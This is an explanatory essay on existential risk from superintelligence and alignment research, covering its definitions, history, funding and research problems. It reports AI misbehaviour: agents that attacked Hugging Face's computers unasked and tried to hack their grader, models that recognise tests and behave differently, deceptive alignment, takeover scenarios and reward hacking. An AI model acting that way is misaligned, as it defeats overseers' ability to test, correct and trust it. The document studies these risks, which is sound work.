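# Existential Risk from Superintelligence as the Organising Aim of AI Alignment Research, and Its Critics

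## What it means to organise alignment research around existential risk

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of its problems are everyday engineering ones, such as a chatbot that flatters its users or a coding program that fakes a passing test. A large part of the field, however, is guided by concern about superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. People may one day build such a system, and if it pursued goals nobody intended, it might kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Many researchers hold that the main purpose of alignment work should be to lower the chance of that outcome. This view is the existential-risk framing. Some critics think the danger is imaginary, while others think it is real but object to making it the field's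 central concern.

### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present use in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss; genocide is local and terminal; the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the harm must be permanent, Bostrom classed even a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from them.

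Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) changed the wording slightly, to "premature" extinction and the loss of potential for "desirable" development. "Premature" is there because every species eventually dies out, and, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out, nobody could act on extinction at the heat death of the universe. "Desirable" brings in a judgement of value, and people disagree about value. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, brought the idea to a wide readership and defines existential risks more briefly, as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord counts three ways this could happen: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. In a passage quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, he declines to set a threshold for how much potential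 must be lost, but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, including irreversible disempowerment. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom measures potential against "technological maturity", a state in which civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature it could ever have. A peaceful world that stopped advancing forever would fall short of that, and Bostrom lists it as an existential catastrophe, calling it permanent stagnation. Ord likewise counts an irrevocable renunciation of further technology. Someone who finds that odd can still agree that extinction would be a catastrophe, and many people who use the term probably have only extinction in mind.

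Calling something an existential risk also does not mean expecting the disaster. Before the first atomic test, some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still calls the test the first existential risk that humans made, because nobody could rule out the disaster with what was known at the time.

### The terms next door

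The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the greater difference between the first two, but he saw it between the second and third, since only the third ends human history. If the survivors of the second outcome rebuilt, the war would have been a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

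Existential risks belong to a wider class, usually called global catastrophic risks, which includes any event that could seriously damage human well-being around the world. "Catastrophic" on its own can refer to much less harm. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. "Catastrophic AI risk" can therefore mean anything from an incident that kills just over 50 people to human extinction, which would kill some eight billion.

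Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk, but many people use the terms as synonyms, and so does the United States Congress. Since December 2022, Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) has defined "existential risk" solely as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and it defines global catastrophic risk separately.

"Long-term risk" is ambiguous in a different way. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four things at once: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A risk can be long-term in one of these senses and near-term in another. Software already in use could entrench inequality for generations, which is a long-term effect of a near-term system. An existential catastrophe,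 which is long-term in the sense of being extreme, could happen next year.

Both sides of the AI debate use "existential risk" and related terms without clearly distinguishing them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. On the critics' side, Joy Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without separating these kinds of harm, and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. On the worried side, an article by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treats "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as equivalents, and a well-known overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses two of these terms without explaining how they differ.

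Swoboda and colleagues propose to clear this up by reading "existential" as "extinction", which is checkable and is what most of the discussion is about. But *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes catastrophes that this reading excludes, such as a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that uses technology to keep the whole world permanently in misery. Greaves adds that some people doubt extinction would be so bad, for instance because they think ethics concerns only people who will exist whatever we do, but that even they may want a term for permanent tyranny. For AI, the narrow reading would exclude some of the outcomes people fear most.

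### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses them. There is no agreed test for either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and called AGI "notoriously ill-defined" in them, partly because many authors bring in consciousness or self-awareness, often without evidence that machines could have either. The definitions used here concern only what a system can do, because a system could outplan every human government whether or not it was conscious. "Most cognitive tasks" is still vague, so two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may be thinking of different tasks.

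Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers, its users or humanity intend. A misaligned system pursues different goals. Alignment is difficult partly because it is hard to specify what one wants. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got his wish, and could no longer eat. It is also difficult because developers, users and humanity may want different things. A developer may want a model to refuse a user's sincere request, and humanity at large may have reason to object to what both of them want. People often call a system "aligned" without saying whose intentions it follows, though a system that obeys its developer perfectly can still endanger everyone else.

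### Four cases

Four imaginary cases show how far apart the ideas of existential risk and misalignment can lie.

| Case | Existential, on the broad definition? | Existential, if the word means extinction? | An alignment failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring system | No | No | Depends on what the employer wanted |
| A pandemic engineered with AI help | Only if humanity never recovers | Only if everyone dies | Not from the user's side |
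| A permanent dictatorship run with obedient AI | Yes | No | Not from the rulers' side |
| A misaligned system that takes over | Yes, with a possible exception | Only if humans die out | Yes |

Suppose a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions and the program marks women down. The harm is real, but local and endurable. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could become irreversible, and Ord's examples of dystopia include worlds that forever fail to recognise some form of injustice. Biased software could therefore conceivably lead to an existential outcome, but it would take far more than one hiring system. If the company wanted the best candidates, the program learned the wrong goal, which is misalignment on a small scale. If the company was content with the bias, the program did what its owner wanted, and the applicants are the ones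 with grounds to complain.

In the second case, a terrorist gets a model's help in designing a virus. Bostrom described a version of this danger without AI in 2002, a "doomsday virus" with a long latency and a high death rate. The paper cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half the vaccinated ones. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be existential if civilisation recovered. The model in this case has done what its user asked. It has failed humanity, and also its developer if the developer trained it to refuse, but serving users more faithfully would have made matters worse. Swoboda and colleagues accordingly treat accidents and misuse as one pathway to extinction and AI with goals of its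 own as another.

The case of the dictatorship depends even more on whose intentions count. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, so that the world from then on reflects the group's values. The systems watch, censor and police exactly as their owners wish, and research that made AI more obedient to whoever runs it would make such a regime easier to build. On the broad definition this is an existential catastrophe if it is permanent, which nobody could know at the time. Greaves considers defining the catastrophe by what actually happens, in which case a tyranny that fell after two centuries would not have been one. She leans towards defining it by the loss of expected value, which people can judge when the tyranny begins.

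The existential-risk framing focuses on AI takeover. Bostrom's early illustration was a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked. The fuller argument adds that systems with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival (instrumental convergence). A takeover that wiped out humans would be existential under every definition, while one that left them alive but powerless would be existential only under the broad one. However, Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord's definition, as Convergence Analysis notes in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, includes any new moral agents that humans create. On that reading, a takeover by machines that went on to fill the future with good lives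 might not count. Much of the writing on AI nevertheless treats permanent human disempowerment as existential regardless of what the machines might do next, which seems sensible because no one could safely assume they would create such a future.

### Two communities

A takeover by AI is the characteristic worry of AI safety, a research community centred on the failures and dangers of capable systems. Not all its members work on superintelligence, and those working on it disagree about which dangers matter most and what work now would reduce them. A research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom used to work, had a stated "focus on extreme risks", which fairly describes much of the field.

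The hiring system belongs to AI ethics, a community centred on justice, accountability and harm in systems already in use. It studies subjects such as privacy, predictive policing and discrimination by algorithms. Prunkl and Whittlestone write that people may choose such work because they feel a duty to people alive today, doubt that anyone can predict advanced AI, or believe that today's problems are as serious as any to come. The two communities overlap, and Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own research between them, on the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI.

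### Three claims inside one framing

The existential-risk framing combines three claims. The risk claim is that superintelligence poses an existential risk. The priority claim is that this risk deserves more attention than other AI problems. The organising claim is that researchers should organise alignment work around this risk.

Someone can accept the risk claim but think that nothing useful can be done about the danger yet, or that people suffering now have a stronger claim to help. Bostrom goes further and proposes a rule of thumb, called maxipok, that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This priority claim needs moral premises about future people that the risk claim does not. Those premises are close to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

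An exchange from the 2010s shows how mixing up the first two claims can lead people to argue about risk when they disagree about priority. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing survey data in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone later concluded that Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed more about how important and tractable the work was at that time than about the risk itself.

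The organising claim needs support beyond the priority claim. Someone who puts existential risk above everything else may decide that preventing a pandemic through biosecurity, or a dictatorship through legal limits on who may control powerful AI, would lower the risk more than alignment research can. Or they may think that alignment researchers learn most by repairing failures they can observe in existing systems, whatever the ultimate aim. One can also hold the organising claim without the priority claim. For example, someone might want society to spend most of its effort on fraud, bias and lost jobs, and leave superintelligence to a small field of specialists because hardly anyone else will work on it.

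Each objection therefore has to be judged against the specific claim it disputes. The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. This could be entirely correct even if the danger from superintelligence is real. Proof that the danger is large, in turn, would not show that alignment research is the best remedy.

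## How the framing took hold, from 1965 to 2026

### From a proviso to an institute

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

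Good said little about the proviso. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine soon, and most of it is about how to build one. According to the writer James Barrat, Good had changed his mind by 1998 and wrote in an autobiographical note that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Later writers took the mechanism of self-improvement from the 1965 paper, but it did not propose any research on control.

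That research began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at the age of 20. ("Singularity" was the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's word for the point at which machines overtake people and the future becomes unpredictable.) At first the institute aimed to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also work out what was right, but he gave up that assumption within a few years. In a 2008 chapter, he argued that a powerful AI could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else. On this view, Good's proviso was a technical problem that people had to solve before the machine existed, because they might not get a second try.

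The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The word "alignment" came into use around the same time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "value alignment", and MIRI called its 2014 research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The field's name therefore comes partly from people who already had superintelligence in mind. One reader guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, in a comment on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of the field posted on LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky started in 2009.

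### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico letter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to readers outside the forums. Much of its content was familiar to Yudkowsky's readers, but it came from an Oxford professor and a university press, and it set out in order how superintelligence might arise, why the first such system might gain decisive power, why its goals might be dangerous, and what its makers could do beforehand. In the last chapter, Bostrom also argued that some talented people should put off work on mathematical and philosophical puzzles that a later generation could solve just as well, and work on making superintelligence safe instead, since only that work had a deadline. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, saying that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

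In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers together with people worried about superintelligence at a private conference in Puerto Rico. The conference led to an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including Russell, Musk, Stephen Hawking and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but did not mention extinction. The attached list of research priorities included unemployment, autonomous weapons and the law on self-driving cars alongside the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

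The letter was broad enough that researchers who would have refused to endorse Bostrom's conclusions could sign it. Alongside the letter, Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. The following year, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, several machine-learning researchers restated the worry in terms of ordinary engineering failures. Research motivated by superintelligence could now pass as normal computer science, which makes it hard to tell from a paper whether its authors accept the existential-risk framing.

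### The philanthropists

Steady funding came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, writing that he doubted its work would lower the risk and that it might raise it. Four years later he was running Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it made risks from advanced AI one of its priorities. Karnofsky now saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years, and he argued that the problem was important, that research could make progress on it and that hardly anyone else was funding such work.

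The last of these reasons is about where an extra dollar does the most good, and it weakens as the field grows. While the field was small, a single large funder with this view made a great difference. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI, gave $5.5 million in 2016 to start a centre led by Russell at Berkeley, and in 2017 granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, in a partnership that gave Karnofsky a seat on the board. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 to reflect its "growing multidonor orientation", according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

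### Companies founded on the worry

The founders of three of the leading AI companies were worried about existential risk from superintelligence before their companies had much to sell. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind's slogan was more optimistic: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale.

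Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December he, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. In an email later released in a lawsuit, Altman had told Musk that AI almost certainly could not be stopped, and that if someone was going to build it, it would be good if that wasn't Google. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful and well-intentioned project came close to AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

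Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded the new company the next year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the idea was to reduce the total risk below what it would have been without Anthropic. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. In his account, a company that built it carefully could publish its safety methods for others to adopt, and competitors would copy its good practices to keep their staff and customers, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

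Amodei also admits that, although a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The same tension was present in all three foundings. For Yudkowsky and Bostrom, concern about superintelligence was a reason to study how to control it, while for the founders it was also a reason to build it before somebody worse did. Alignment research thereby gained well-paid jobs and access to the strongest models, inside the organisations whose products it was meant to make safe. Whether the founders' interests shaped their beliefs is a separate question, which bears on their motives more than on the danger.

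### The worry goes public

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the argument had reached newspapers and parliaments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, but no company paused.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. In its single sentence the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed that risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 people signed at the start. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, for their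 work on neural networks. (Yann LeCun, who shared it with them, did not sign.)

After this it became difficult to call the risk claim a fringe opinion. However, the sentence commits its signatories to less than people often suppose. It gives no probability or date, does not rank extinction above bias, fraud or any other problem with AI, and does not mention alignment research. Someone who wanted treaties and no technical research could have signed it in good faith.

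OpenAI adopted the organising claim much more explicitly that July, when it set up its Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling a superintelligence, and was promised a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It planned to train an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, test it thoroughly, and then run it at very large scale to align later systems.

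The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike, who then joined Anthropic, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The episode shows that a company can state the aim publicly, give it a budget and a deadline, and drop the arrangement within a year without having to answer to anyone outside. It is poor evidence about whether the research plan could have worked, because the team did not get the four years it was meant to have.

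The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The 2015 letter had called for more research, and the new statement made that research a condition of going ahead. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The list grew from about 800 names to more than 100,000, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The preamble mentions extinction last, after lost jobs, lost freedoms and threats to national security, so that people with quite different fears could sign.

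### 2026

By the summer of 2026 the companies were using AI for a growing share of their own research, and staff began to describe Good's feedback loop as close. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies released the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI does much of the research.

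AI staff asked the US for a way to pace AI in a letter that had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September. They included Amodei, Leike, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented beside his signature that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". The letter itself is more restrained. It does not contain the word "extinction", and the signatories wanted the option of slowing down rather than a slowdown itself.

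On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he was leaving the AI industry. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's had but felt locked in a race because they trusted no rival to behave as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though not fake, and objected to private companies making such a decision on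 their own. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time senior colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right, that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed the company was doing what it could, but wrote that it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that the most senior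 employees were the most worried.

Hubinger's number is one person's judgement, and the posts contain no new argument for the danger. They are better evidence about the state of the research, because the person in charge of alignment at a company founded to make AI safe said the research was not clearly on track, and he had no obvious reason to understate its progress.

A few days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of two essays. He writes that two things had persuaded him that the industry must slow down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, roughly since the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was slight, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months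 a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a catastrophe as California's law defines the term, but far short of an existential one.

He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. In his view, the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the purpose of slowing down is to do alignment research. The argument also implies that much of the earlier theoretical work, done before such models existed, had little chance of success, which the researchers who did that work would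 dispute.

The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Altman and Musk responded favourably, but asked why anyone should let the industry police itself, least of all the company that was winning.

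Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, goes some way to meet that objection, since it concerns what the law should require. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he writes, because a single defector could put the public at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the proposals for American legislation:

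1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers that include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company.
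3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One method would be a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, and he wants to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies do not lose their lead by slowing down.

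At the same time, Anthropic itself postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out. The shorter wait is consistent with his argument that no company can realistically slow down much by itself. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, to be revised over time.

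### How many people, and how much money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, from September 2025, is the most detailed recent headcount. It estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. The author listed organisations (67 active ones on the technical side), looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an informed guess for each.

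The total could be wrong in either direction. Readers pointed out that the list included one organisation twice and that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic looked low. Another reader noticed that the author kept raising the counts for past years as overlooked groups were found, and suggested that the current figure might be 50 to 100 per cent too small. The count also leaves out staff who do safety research only part of the time. But it covers all of AI safety, including work on making chatbots resist abuse, and nobody has established how many of the 1,100 would give existential risk as their reason for doing the job. The figures are over a year old, and spending has grown very fast since.

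Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates AI safety funding from public information and best guesses. Manifund is one of the smaller funders on the list. The table gives the estimates in millions of US dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
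| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit's own funds |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | A pool of more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Various |

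The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some dollars twice because funders also give to one another. They exclude government spending and companies' spending on their own safety teams, which may be very large. They also include work that has little to do with extinction, such as the OpenAI Foundation's work on how AI affects young people.

Coefficient Giving dominates the list, and its own figures differ a little from Manifund's. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 combines two funds from Coefficient Giving's public grants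 database, which do not cover quite the same work.

The organising claim shapes how Coefficient Giving distributes this money. In September 2026 it invited people to found new AI safety organisations and offered from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on how far along each one was. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk, but the filter would still exclude a proposal to study biased hiring software.

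Much of this wealth also depends on the AI industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to the field if the leading companies lost about 80 per cent of their value within two years. The OpenAI Foundation's assets and the donations of AI company employees would shrink with them, and Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI too. One of the people Chen consulted replied that the money might matter much less then, presumably because such a crash would suggest superintelligence was further off.

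## Which research problems the framing selects, and what it leaves out

### From an imagined catastrophe to an experiment

No superintelligence exists to experiment on, so researchers who accept the organising claim work backwards from the catastrophe. They imagine how a superintelligence could cause it, ask which failure would allow this, and look for a version of that failure in existing models.

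*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind chooses research problems. The team starts from what would make the arrival of AGI go well and picks a "North Star", such as getting future models to believe that nobody is testing them. It then chooses a proxy task that it can measure on current models and that should track progress towards the North Star. The choice of proxy matters a great deal because scores on a bad one can improve without any progress towards the North Star.

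Suppose a superintelligence writes the software for a country's power grid and hides a flaw that no engineer can find. This could happen only if people approved work they could not judge. Current training makes that more likely, because companies reward models for answers that evaluators like, and a system more able than its evaluators might learn to produce work that only looks good. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise systems more able than their supervisors.

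In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe amplified oversight, which aims for a judgement as good as a person would reach after understanding all the AI's reasons and reflecting on them without limit. One method is to have two copies of a model point out the flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, in the hope that each will expose what the judge would have missed. Researchers can test this now by giving a judge a graduate-level physics question that the judge could not answer alone, and using the known answer to check whether the exchange helps. The method assumes that people can judge the simpler questions that make up a hard one, but Shah and colleagues concede that people may be systematically biased even about those.

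Deceptive alignment is a harder case, in which a model has goals its developers did not intend but behaves well in training and testing because it expects this to serve those goals later. The imagined catastrophe is a takeover by a system that passed every test. In current models, researchers can study whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Nanda recounts that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, for misaligned behaviour, the model showed none, apparently because it had realised it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activity while it worked. The model stopped treating the situation as a test, and they could try the evaluation again. This showed that a model can notice a test and act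 on it, which deceptive alignment requires, but not that the model had hidden long-term goals.

If a misaligned model could pass every test of its behaviour, researchers would need to look inside it. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Shah and colleagues hoped it could reveal models that only appear aligned, or show whether a model's explanation of an answer matches its real reasoning. They wrote that the research could not yet do this.

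In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain some of the information in the original activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model's internal activity reflected a belief that it was being evaluated, but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

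### Five problems without a superintelligence

Some researchers reached much the same problems without starting from a catastrophe. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, started from accidents, in which a designer has some objective in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

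1. Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
2. Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision.
3. Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask people about every object.
4. Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
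5. Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

In the first two cases the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the third the objective is right but impractical to check often, and in the last two the robot learns badly. Amodei and colleagues wrote that invoking superintelligent agents with badly specified goals can make the discussion needlessly speculative, and that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents".

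Ordinary robots and a superintelligence nevertheless raise the same problems. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device is an extreme case of negative side effects. The proposed remedies also fail in ways that matter more as systems become more powerful. If a designer penalises a robot for any change to its surroundings, it will also resist changes that people make. That is a nuisance in an office robot, but a superintelligence that prevented people from changing anything would have taken control of the future. The designer could instead compare what the robot does with what would have happened had it done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

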